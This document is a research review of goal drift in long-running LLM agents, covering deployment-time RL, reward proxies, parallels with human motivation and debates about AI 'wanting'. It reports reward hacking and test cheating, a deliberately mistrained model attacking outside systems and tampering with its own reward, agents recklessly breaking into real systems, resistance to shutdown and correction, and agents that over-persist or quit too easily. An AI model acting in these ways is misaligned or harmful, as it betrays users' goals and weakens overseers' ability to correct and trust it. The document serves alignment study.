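Suppose a model is trained on thousands of programming tasks. In some, the user wants a redesign, and in others, the user wants the program to stay exactly as it is. The model can't score well by treating every task the same way, so it has to use the goal in its prompt. In the notation π(a | h, g), training makes the choice of action a depend more strongly on the goal g. The model would learn a general habit of following its assigned goal, which it could apply to tasks it had never seen.

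Now suppose that all the training comes from a single port from Zig to Rust. Every attempt has the same goal, so reading it doesn't improve the model's results. Training can make translation into Rust more likely regardless of the prompt. The model might then keep translating into Rust after compaction had removed the instruction, or after the user had switched to C++.

Whether a model develops a general habit or an attachment to one goal depends on where its updates come from. Cursor's frequent updates draw on many users' sessions, so they could build a general habit but not an attachment to one user's project. A private copy that learns from one person's corrections is in between. It might learn that this user never wants a redesign, which would help until the user's preference changed. Only updates from the task itself could attach a model to that task's goal.

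Researchers have trained models within a single task, though not to prevent drift. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on one scientific or programming problem while the model tries to solve it. The model makes many attempts, software scores each one (for example, by how fast the code runs), and training updates the weights. The model doesn't have to generalise to other problems. With an open model, the method set new records on almost every problem the researchers tried.

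This works because the model can attempt the same problem repeatedly and get a quick, reliable score each time. But someone who asks for a program to be ported usually wants it done once. The difficulty is also different, because in a search for a better solution the score already defines what counts as better, and the model has to find a solution that improves it.

### What one reward at the end can teach

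Consider a task of 1,000 steps with a single pass/fail reward at the end. The average information in that reward depends on p, the agent's chance of passing:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result provides the most information, an average of one bit, when the probability of a pass, p, is 50%. The average falls to about 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, because a pass is then almost certain.

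If the agent starts redesigning the program at step 300 and fails, the reward doesn't show which of the 1,000 steps went wrong, and identifying that step takes about ten bits. The reward also arrives when the task is over, 700 steps after the drift began, so updating the weights then can help only with later tasks.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord calculates that if an attempt at a long task takes a million tokens, a pass/fail reward provides less than one bit of information per million tokens. A model learning to predict text gets roughly three bits per token. Ord cautions that these figures are limits on the information available, not measures of how much a model learns, and that rewards for partial success could raise the limit for long tasks.

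*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits of information a model gets from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of what it learns from predicting text is irrelevant to that task. A model that can already almost do a task may therefore improve quickly. The argument assumes that the reward is exactly right.

Reinforcement can work this way over many attempts, but not within a single one. Suppose agents that regularly reread the user's request pass 55% of the time, and agents that don't pass 50% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,600 attempts of each kind. A developer with many users can collect that many, but one long port provides only one attempt.

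Rewards for intermediate progress can arrive sooner. If a judge gives a pass or fail every 100 steps of a 1,000-step task, the ten rewards contain up to ten bits, and a fail could come at step 400 instead of at the end. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) tested rewards for individual steps on phone-operation tasks. On tasks of 14 or more steps, ordinary GRPO with a reward only at the end stopped improving after about 200 training steps, and the agent fell into loops, while training with a reward for each step continued to improve. However, SOLAR-RL calculates these rewards after the attempt, so they help identify bad steps but arrive too late to correct them.

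A model may not need rewards for every step if it trains on enough varied attempts. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks, rewarding only final results, and the model topped the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps. The method ensures that attempts at a task have different outcomes and limits how far training moves the model from its earlier behaviour. The "drift" in the title refers to this movement, not to losing a goal.

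### Why not just remind the agent?

A judge must compare the agent's work with the user's goal to detect at step 400 that the agent is redesigning the program. A scaffold with such a judge could send the agent a message telling it to restore the feature it removed, because the user asked for the same program. The message can affect the next action, and the user can read or delete it. A weight update from one bad score would only make the recent actions somewhat less likely.

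An update is worthwhile only if it does something the message alone doesn't, and one possible benefit is that its effect lasts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on the better answers it gives after reading feedback, so that it can later give them without the feedback. If a monitor has to make the same correction in every project, training on those corrections could eventually make them unnecessary.

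*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) applies this idea to each of an agent's turns, using a written diagnosis of the turn as a hint. The diagnosis provided most of the benefit. Removing the final outcome and the turn's observation lowered the score by only one point, while using the observation alone lowered it by 4.5 points. The method therefore trains the model's weights with much the same kind of text that a good reminder would contain.

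The best argument for updating an agent's weights during deployment is that some agents, including some in the share-trading simulation, know their goal and still don't act on it. A reminder gives these agents little new information. Training could in principle change how strongly the stated goal influences their actions when the history in their context pushes them away from it. Nobody has tested whether RL during deployment does this.

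Another alternative is to store lessons outside the model. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) proposes keeping the weights fixed, because updating them throughout a search is slow and expensive. Practical lessons and ideas for better solutions are instead saved in a memory that changes during the search. A stored note also suits a goal that matters to only one task, because the scaffold can discard it afterwards.

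### Training agents to persist before release

Developers already use reinforcement learning on long tasks before they release a model, and it helps agents finish more of them. In *T1* (2026), a base model scored 18.9 on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks at a computer's command line. Fine-tuning on examples raised its score to 23.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 27.9. On a separate set of hard tasks, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 28.3% and then to 38.0%. The tests score only results, so they don't show whether the gains came from better skills, better focus or both.

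*KLong* (2026) reports that a full attempt at a very long task can take more than 12 hours, which makes it infeasible to train on whole attempts from the start. *KLong* instead starts with a short time limit and raises it in stages, and cuts each attempt into overlapping pieces that fit in the context window.

Training on longer sequences can teach an agent habits that shorter ones don't. *From Player to Master* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that maintains an agent's memory over a series of games. The agent improved more steadily over long sessions when this model was trained on five-turn sequences rather than two-turn ones, and the gap grew as the agent gathered evidence from more games. With five-turn training, the agent learned to keep useful hypotheses and revise those that turned out to be wrong.

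Cursor has trained its model, Composer, to summarize its own context, a skill that is closer to keeping a goal. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) explains how the company includes this summarizing, called compaction, in reinforcement learning. The reward for the finished task applies to every token Composer writes along the way, including the summaries. Training therefore makes Composer more likely to write summaries that lead to success and less likely to write ones that lose something important.

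This halved the performance lost to compaction, compared with a carefully written summary prompt. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the prompted ones had more than 5,000. In one task, Composer worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. Its summary began with the user's goal, then covered what it had done and what was still broken.

A reward like this protects a user's conditions only if the final test checks them. If a user forbids internet access but the test checks only the finished program, training doesn't reward the model for using space in a short summary to record that rule. Composer's summary of the Doom task also records that Composer had altered vm.js, a program the user had supplied to run the game. A test of whether the game ran wouldn't show whether the user minded this change.

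An agent can also be too persistent. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one, and varied how much of each example it learned from. They then gave it eight attempts at each command-line task.

| Tokens used from each example | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
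|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 24 | 78 |
| About 8,000 | 25 | 97 |
| About 12,000 | 29 | 111 |
| About 16,000 | 26 | 110 |

Models trained on only the start of each example tended to stop too early. Longer examples taught them to recover from errors, but the gains ended at about 12,000 tokens. With 16,000, successful attempts took 12.7 rounds on average instead of 10.8, which Dang and colleagues interpret as over-persistence. The difference is small, and the models were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't take longer effort as a measure of better focus. Choosing suitable long examples helped more than adding all of them, raising the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126.

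None of these experiments measured goal drift. Menon and colleagues call for better training to reduce it but don't test any. Their comparison of thinking and standard models can't isolate the effect of one kind of training on drift, because the two versions may differ in more than one part of their training.

A direct experiment would test an open model in the share-trading simulation, both from the beginning and after it inherits another model's drift. Researchers would then give the model more reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks with varied goals and repeat the tests. A second copy would get the same amount of training with a single fixed goal, to distinguish a general habit of pursuing the assigned goal from attachment to one particular goal. The tests should also include a legitimate change of goal, because otherwise a model that had only learned to resist any change would score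 well.

### When the reward is not the goal

Behdin and colleagues assume, as is common in reinforcement learning, that a reward function can express an agent's goals. After release, however, developers have to use whatever signals they can collect, and most of these are proxies, or measurable substitutes, for what the user wants.

| Signal | How it can improve without serving the user |
|---|---|
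| The user accepts the work | The user hasn't noticed what is missing |
| The tests pass | The code meets the tests but not the request |
| The user returns often | The job is still unfinished |

Suppose honest work passes a test 60% of the time and cheating always passes. If the model cheats in 10% of its attempts, the average score is 0.64. Cheating then scores 0.36 above the average, and honest work scores 0.04 below it on average, so training makes cheating more common even though honest work usually succeeds.

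If the checker gives every cheat it detects a score of zero, cheating scores lower on average than honest work once the checker catches more than 40% of cheats. But if the task is so hard that honest work passes only 5% of the time, the checker has to catch more than 95%. Long tasks are likely to make this problem worse, because they are harder to complete honestly and leave more work to inspect.

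*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) measured a small case of this divergence in a model that draws a box around the object a person intends to use. The reward depended only on the position of the box. Training raised the share of correct boxes by 1.4 percentage points, but the share of answers with a correct box and the wrong type of object also rose, from 4.01% to 4.98%. Among the boxes that training newly corrected, 15.8% came with the wrong object, so part of the gain in box accuracy came without correct identification of the object.

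Cheating has also become a problem in tests of frontier models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method the task forbids. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

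METR doesn't establish what caused the cheating, and notes that prompt wording can affect how often it happens. But the result ranges from 11 to 270 hours depending on how the grader scores the cheating attempts. A training system that accepted them as successes would reward the model for breaking the rules of its task.

### What a model learns from cheating

Training can teach a model the wrong general habit. If the model can cheat on many different training tasks, it can learn to look for a grader to satisfy, because that is what the tasks have in common.

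Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model on 80 environments they knew it could cheat in. It learned to cheat there, then went much further in new simulations, attacking other organisations' systems to get an answer key and tampering with its own reward. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

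The model appeared aligned when it could see no grader or had no harmful way to raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought rewards beyond the current task. It had become more persistent in pursuing the score rather than the goal it was given, and an ordinary instruction-following test could easily have missed this change. The training environments were deliberately bad, so the experiment shows what a developer risks by neglecting them, not what normal training does.

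Training a model on even minor cheating can have wider effects. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* trained models on examples of gaming a measure in low-stakes, single-turn tasks. The models then cheated in longer tasks, such as a chess game, and some gave answers about avoiding deletion. The study used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so it is evidence about the effects of learning to cheat, whichever method teaches it.

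Agents can pick up similar problems from their own experience without changes to their weights. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that updated their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after each task. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed the task but not on whether they had done so safely. In the selected test runs, these updates raised the completion rate from 35.7% to 47.2%.

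The updated assistants failed safety tests 32% of the time, compared with 24% for the original ones, across 3,435 attempts each. Rules that had been useful in one task carried over to others where they did harm. For example, one assistant built a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

The size of that gap is uncertain, because Das and colleagues used software that rewrote the tests to find cases where only the updated assistant failed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that repeated feedback on success may make agents focus so much on the goal that they neglect safety constraints. This hypothesis fits the SEABench results. If a user's conditions are part of the goal, an agent that completes more tasks by ignoring them is drifting from its goal.

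### The danger of pursuing a goal too firmly

Even when the reward matches the goal, an agent that sticks to its goal more firmly may be harder to redirect. Menon and colleagues warn that drift-resistant agents may lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from the people in charge. They also point out that an agent with a harmful hidden aim is currently less dangerous if it can't pursue that aim steadily. Preventing goal drift would remove this accidental protection.

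Their own results suggest that a model can both resist drift and accept a new goal. GPT-5.1 best resisted drift inherited from another model, and it also switched reliably when the system prompt changed from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B readily adopted another model's drift and failed to switch. In both tests, Qwen's actions followed the history in its context more than the current goal. A stronger general habit of following the current goal could therefore make an agent both less prone to drift and easier to redirect, while attachment to one goal would also reduce drift but make the agent harder to redirect.

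Agents that keep to their task and ignore the harm it causes are a more serious danger. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

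Anthropic found that the models never pursued any aim outside their exercises, although in some cases they tried to stop the task. By the usual behavioural measure, they hadn't drifted. The problem was what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to cause harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Mythos 5 also kept interpreting evidence of real systems as part of a simulation. When researchers replayed its run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

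A reminder to complete the exercise would not have helped, because the goal stated in the prompts didn't include a limit on which systems the models were allowed to attack. A person doing the same exercise would be expected to stop and ask, but a model trained only to succeed has less reason to do so.

### Training an agent to stop

Training can set limits on an agent's persistence. If every training task has a permitted solution, stopping never earns a reward, so continuing is better whenever the agent has any chance of success. A developer can change this by including impossible tasks in which only stopping earns a reward.

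Suppose stopping scores 1 on an impossible task and 0 on a possible one. Let b be the probability that the task is impossible, and s the agent's chance of success if it is possible. Continuing then earns (1 − b)s on average and stopping earns b, so stopping is better when

b > s ÷ (1 + s)

If s is 50%, the agent should stop once it is more than one-third sure that the task is impossible. If s is 10%, it should stop at about 9%. With these rewards, an agent would give up on hard but possible tasks even when it had very little doubt about them. Developers therefore have to balance the rewards, because training that prevents recklessness could also produce agents that quit too easily.

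Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos 5. It had built training environments with legitimate obstacles, where the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around them. Weak early evidence suggested these environments made the model lazier. Employees also preferred a version trained without the environments and with an added penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released that version. It now considers removing the environments a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

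A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of such environments. It then measured biased reasoning, such as explaining away a rule or a sign that a system was real, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to respect limits. The experiment didn't measure whether the retrained model still persisted on difficult but solvable tasks.

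Newer models also behave better, though not well enough. In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In other tasks that the models couldn't complete without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it 59% of the time, Opus 5 15% and Mythos 5.1 never. Anthropic had changed several parts of its training by then, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the environments that reward stopping.

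The agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Training a model to recognise when it should stop will do little good if the scaffold keeps prompting it to continue.

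## Does human motivation work in a way that could be copied?

Deployment RL is appealing partly because of a comparison with people. Small satisfactions along the way seem to keep someone working on a four-year doctoral thesis, so earning rewards during a task might keep an agent on its goal too. But people learn from rewards they have received, which changes their later behaviour, and also act on rewards they expect, which can change their behaviour at once. Persistence within a single task depends heavily on expected reward, and an LLM agent can already do something similar without any update to its weights. People are also an imperfect model because they too lose track of their goals and rely on reminders.

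### How progress becomes rewarding

The standard account of reward learning in the brain takes its mathematics from reinforcement learning. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague used this mathematics to explain recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. When a monkey received juice unexpectedly, these neurons fired in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the burst moved to the signal, and the juice caused no extra firing. If the juice then didn't arrive, firing dropped when it was due.

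The neurons therefore seem to track the error in a prediction of reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received at this step, V(s) is the learner's estimate of future reward from its current situation s, and s′ is the situation it moves to. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a student values their prospects of finishing a thesis at 40. An experiment then works on the first try, which raises the value to 50. The student has received nothing yet, so r is zero. With γ = 0.99,

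δ = 0 + 0.99 × 50 − 40 = 9.5

The progress produces a positive signal long before the student reaches the goal. Learning then moves V(s) a little towards the better estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) rises from 40 to 40.95, so the student will be slightly more optimistic the next time they are in that position.

The prediction error δ depends on surprise. If the student had been certain that the experiment would work, V(s) would already have been 49.5 and δ would have been zero. In the dull stretches of a long project, everything goes as expected, so the prediction error does little to keep a person working, and someone who continues is responding to the value of the goal itself.

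### Acting on reward without learning

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment with rats that separates the two uses of reward. The rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and they came to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt, a state they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, before tasting the salt again.

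They had not learned from any new reward that the lever was good. Their knowledge of the lever had stayed the same, but their present need had changed its value to them. Dopamine seems to matter for this immediate attraction as well as for learning. In experiments that Salamone and Correa review in *The Mysterious Motivational Functions of Mesolimbic Dopamine* (2012), rats with reduced dopamine function still ate, but they became less willing to work for food they preferred and settled for plainer food they could get without working.

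People can also make a distant reward more motivating by imagining it. Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic Future Thinking Reduces Reward Delay Discounting*, offered people a choice between money now and more money later. They chose the later money more often when the offer mentioned something they had planned for around that date, such as a holiday. This matters because ordinary discounting gives distant rewards little weight. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day, a reward 300 days away counts for about 5% of its value.

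Imagining of this kind requires a model of how the world works. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) cites psychological research showing that people use such models to plan actions and to set abstract goals beyond what they can see.

An LLM agent can be guided by expected results in a similar sense, whether or not it feels anything about them. If a test report shows that 40 tests still fail, the model can work out which change is most likely to fix them and make it next. Adding the report to the context changes the probabilities of the model's next action, while its weights stay the same. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning made this influence explicit by raising an agent's score for clicking "Marketing" after earlier successes.

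The brain may also adapt to rewards partly in this way. *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposes that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which can then learn within a task through its activity alone. In simulations, the researchers' networks adapted to new problems even after their weights were frozen. If the theory is right, training an agent with reinforcement learning before release and then letting it adapt in its context window is closer to how humans learn than it looks.

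### How the brain holds a goal

The prefrontal cortex also keeps goals active. In *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) argue that it does this by maintaining patterns of activity that represent a goal and bias the rest of the brain towards actions that serve it. Their main example is a test in which someone sees the word "green" printed in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is the stronger habit, so the person has to keep the instruction active to answer correctly.

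An agent that inherits 30 quarters of bad trades is in a comparable position, because its one line of instructions competes with a strong pattern. But the goal stays in the agent's context without any effort, unless compaction removes it. It may still fail to influence the agent's next action.

Damage to the frontal lobes can remove that influence while leaving other abilities intact. *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients who were sent on simple errands in a shopping area. They did well on intelligence tests and had the skills for each errand, but they left errands unfinished and broke the rules of the task. Testing each skill separately would have missed the problem, much as a time horizon can't show whether an agent failed through lack of skill or lack of focus.

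Much of human persistence consists of returning to a goal after not thinking about it for a while. A student who spends four years on a thesis doesn't keep that goal active in the prefrontal cortex the whole time. The student sleeps, has lunch and thinks about other things, then resumes work because of a memory, a habit or an open document on the desk.

### People drift and use reminders too

Healthy people can also know what they should do and fail to do it. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) studied this failure, called goal neglect, in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*. People watched pairs of letters and digits flash up, and read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each sequence, a plus sign meant they should read from the right, and a minus sign meant they should read from the left. Some people ignored the sign, even though they could explain the rule when asked. This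 was common among patients with frontal damage and healthy people with low scores on a test of general reasoning.

The trading agents that named the right goal but kept the wrong shares behaved similarly. In a second study, *Goal Neglect and Spearman's g* (2008), Duncan, Parr and colleagues found that neglect increased with the complexity of the instructions for the whole task and depended much less on what people had to do at any given moment. Zhao's models were likewise less accurate on the same first steps when those steps belonged to a longer task. The causes may differ, but both people and models could know a rule and still fail to follow it.

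People also often forget to do something at the right time, which psychologists call a failure of prospective memory. In *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2009), participants answered blocks of questions and were sometimes interrupted partway through one block by another. They knew they had to return to the unfinished block, but they often went on to something new. Reminders helped, and so did a pause that gave them time to think about what came next.

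People can prepare for such moments by forming an implementation intention, a plan that ties an action to a situation. For example, someone whose goal is to exercise more might plan, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go to the gym." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, argues that the situation then prompts the action, so the person doesn't have to keep the goal in mind.

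Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65, meaning that people with a plan did 0.65 standard deviations better on average than people without one. If the results are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68% of the time.

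Later evidence suggests that 0.65 is too high for many everyday goals. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) conducted a much larger review of 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. For physical activity, Bélanger-Gravel, Godin and Amireault (2013) found an effect of 0.31, which lowers the 68% to about 59%. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to plan their visits and found no increase in attendance.

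Still, the idea suggests a better design for goal reminders, which is to tie them to specific actions. A reminder such as "If you are about to delete an email, check that the user has approved it" appears when the agent needs it, whereas a reminder every ten turns usually doesn't. A scaffold can detect that the agent is trying to delete something more reliably than most people can notice a chosen moment in their day. The agent may still ignore the reminder, so the scaffold should also be able to block the tool call when the action is dangerous.

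### Comparing a person with an agent

| | A person on a long project | An LLM agent on a long task |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward signal | Circuits in the brain, many of them inborn | A test, a judge model or users' responses |
| How often it arrives | Whenever events are better or worse than expected | Often once per attempt in training, and usually never during use |
| Does it change the learner during the task? | Yes | Normally no, although new text changes its behaviour |
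| Where the goal comes from | Chosen, assigned or both | Assigned |
| What survives a break | Memories, habits and skills | The prompt, summaries and files that the scaffold keeps |

The source of the reward signal is probably the hardest part to copy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, that the brain has two systems. The learning subsystem starts out largely untrained and learns from experience. The steering subsystem is mostly inborn and sets the priorities and reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

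An engineer's drives, such as curiosity or a wish for approval, become attached to a project through learning and imagination. This happens even when the project is porting a program to Rust, where no inborn circuit can recognise progress. An LLM agent's developer could define a reward for the port directly, but the agent could then again learn to satisfy a proxy instead of the goal.

The difference in timing is just as large. A person can learn from each surprise and use the lesson later the same day. Even Cursor's frequently updated Composer learns mostly from other people's sessions. A closer copy of the human process would need a judge to estimate V(s) after every step of the current user's task, and a scaffold with such a judge could just send the agent a message instead of training it.

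In a review of 35 years of research, Locke and Latham (2002) report that assigned goals work about as well as goals people helped to set, provided someone explains the reason for them. A scaffold could easily include the purpose of a task in its reminders. For example, if a user wants a faithful port because other programs depend on its exact behaviour, a reminder that includes this purpose gives the agent a reason to leave unpopular features alone.

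But human motivation did not evolve to keep people on goals that somebody else assigned. People get bored, change careers and decide that a project was a mistake, sometimes out of good judgment and sometimes through drift. An agent with a full copy of human motivation would have competing wants of its own, which might pull it away from the user's task.

### What memory would change

People and agents also differ in what they remember after a break. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, because whatever a model learns in its context disappears when the conversation ends. Scaffolds get around this with notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that these notes work the same way as compaction summaries, since both carry text into a fresh context.

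A model also has to use notes only when they are relevant. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about apples, but Kimi K2.5 always brings it up. An old subgoal in an agent's notes could distract the agent in the same way.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that better memory will make agents much more useful on long tasks. A person with severe amnesia could follow written instructions for simple office work but would never learn the common errors and exceptions. People also use memories of particular events to organise the many parts of a large job. Herd suggests that agents may have done well in METR's measurements partly because the tasks needed little memory.

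The same memory could shift what an agent aims at. In Herd's example of a harmless lesson, an agent learns which folder a report belongs in. But an agent might also conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and save that as a belief. The wording of its instruction to be helpful to people would stay the same, but the agent would apply it differently. A goal reminder wouldn't correct this change, because it repeats the words, and the new belief changes how the agent interprets them.

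This danger applies to written notes as well as to weight updates. The assistants in SEABench showed a simple version of it when they carried useful rules into tasks where those rules did harm. In a later comment under *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Herd was somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, but still "not-very-optimistic" overall.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

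Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that if long tasks require something like human wanting, a developer who trains an agent to finish them will also create an agent with wants. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. He uses a behaviourist definition, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it through many different obstacles, whatever happens inside the system.

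By this definition, a chess program wants checkmate. Long real-world tasks bring surprises, so a system that stopped pursuing its goal after each one would rarely finish. Soares concludes that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at such tasks without more of this wanting.

He also claims, with what he admits is less argument, that the system may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want good food, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. An AI that had become very good at removing obstacles might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

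Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied in the comments that the argument relies on two meanings of "want". A model may be good at working out which action would get the most X, and equally good at doing so for Y, so you can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. The danger comes from a system that wants the same thing whatever the prompt, and success at long tasks doesn't show that a model is like this.

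A defender of Soares answered by quoting an earlier comment in which Soares argued that reality is too unpredictable for an AI to just write out a complete plan for people to check. If a research project has 30 experiments with two possible results each, a complete plan needs more than a billion branches. Something therefore has to keep reasoning as the results arrive, and that reasoner needs to be safe.

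Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, asked why you couldn't just prompt the model for a good action after each result. Each answer could be sensible without the model caring about the final outcome. He imagined training an AI for a six-month objective by having a person review an hour of its work at a time and rate how useful it looked. He thought such an AI would be more likely to want to please the reviewer than to want to achieve the six-month objective. He accepted that this kind of training might make the AI perform worse.

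An LLM agent works much as Greenblatt described, since the scaffold calls the model after every result and supplies the goal each time. The share-trading experiments also support Christiano's distinction, because GPT-5.1 resisted drift but still switched goals when its prompt changed.

However, Greenblatt also said his argument would weaken if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, and developers now use far more of it on long tasks. Christiano expected that models which score well in many settings would tend to be motivated by reward, or by something correlated with it. Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model learned to pursue the score across settings, which fits Christiano's prediction better than it fits a special link with long tasks.

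Current agents clearly want things in Soares's weak sense, since they keep working around obstacles for hours. The evidence for his second claim is more limited. In Anthropic's security incidents, models pursued an assigned task too hard, and the mistrained model shows that a bad reward can produce a different target. Neither shows that finishing long tasks is enough to give a model a lasting aim of its own.

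Byrnes, in a later review of the post, agrees that reliable pursuit of long-term goals and worrying goal-directedness describe the same behaviour, but argues that this doesn't settle whether AI will be dangerous. An AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override the task when the two conflict. Developers might be able to build an AI whose wants don't extend to resisting them. People could also decline to build fully autonomous systems. Anthropic tried the first approach in training environments that rewarded a model for stopping.

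### Can training teach a model to stay on track?

Another dispute is whether reinforcement learning gives models a general ability to persist. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that it wouldn't. He defined real agency as staying on target even when a task becomes far more complex than the patterns the model memorised in training. In March 2025, he thought language models were still as terrible at this as in the days of GPT-3.5. His examples were software agents that broke down in complex programs and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops.

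In the comments, one reader agreed that this was the key ability but thought models had been improving at it for years. The reader argued that training on many varied tasks should teach general agency skills that transfer to new tasks. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only a "fixed-horizon" agency. In Ruthenis's view, more training would let models work for slightly longer at steeply rising cost, but would never teach them a method that works for tasks of any length.

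Another commenter thought the difficulty was knowledge rather than persistence. The commenter expected models to manage long tasks that a capable stranger could take over at any point by reading the notes, but to struggle with tasks that depend on many interconnected facts about one project. A person absorbs those facts over weeks, while a model has to fit them into its context. Ruthenis replied that even the easier tasks require the worker to know which facts to keep.

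The Bun port is strong evidence against the claim that software agents break down in complex programs. It also fits the commenter's distinction, because a fresh agent could take over a piece of the work. EdgeBench's 12-hour runs are a better test of a single agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better in them than in separate short attempts.

Ruthenis said that his other predictions might not hold if AI solved mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Ruthenis had expected reports of AI innovation to turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, but this one was not misleading or cherry-picked.

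Even a forecaster who expected faster progress has had to revise predictions early. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten January forecasts five months before they were due. One was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The forecaster at first thought this prediction had clearly failed, then found the result more ambiguous.

The idea of a fixed horizon is harder to rule out. Measured horizons have grown to about a working week, but each increase came with new models and more training. Models may be learning a general method, or each generation may have a longer limit. To find out which, researchers would have to train a model on tasks up to a certain length and test it on much longer ones that needed no new skills. Either way, the practical prediction that these models would remain unable to do long autonomous work has failed.

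### Does an agent need to keep learning?

In *My AGI safety research* (2026), Byrnes still holds that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which differs from language models and is more powerful. On this view, spending months on an unfamiliar problem changes a person's brain, and notes are a poor substitute for that change in a model with frozen weights.

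*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, also by Byrnes, argues for part of this. It describes a model trained to imitate a learner that improves through millions of steps of temporal-difference learning, the method behind the δ formula. The learner's weights would keep changing, but the model's weights are frozen after training, so the model would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations. Byrnes thinks this is impossible.

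One reply in the discussion is that a model could first learn something in its context, and further training could then store the lesson in its weights. Dong and colleagues did this with small puzzle games. This would be continual learning through repeated weight updates, so it avoids the limit on frozen weights but doesn't refute Byrnes's argument.

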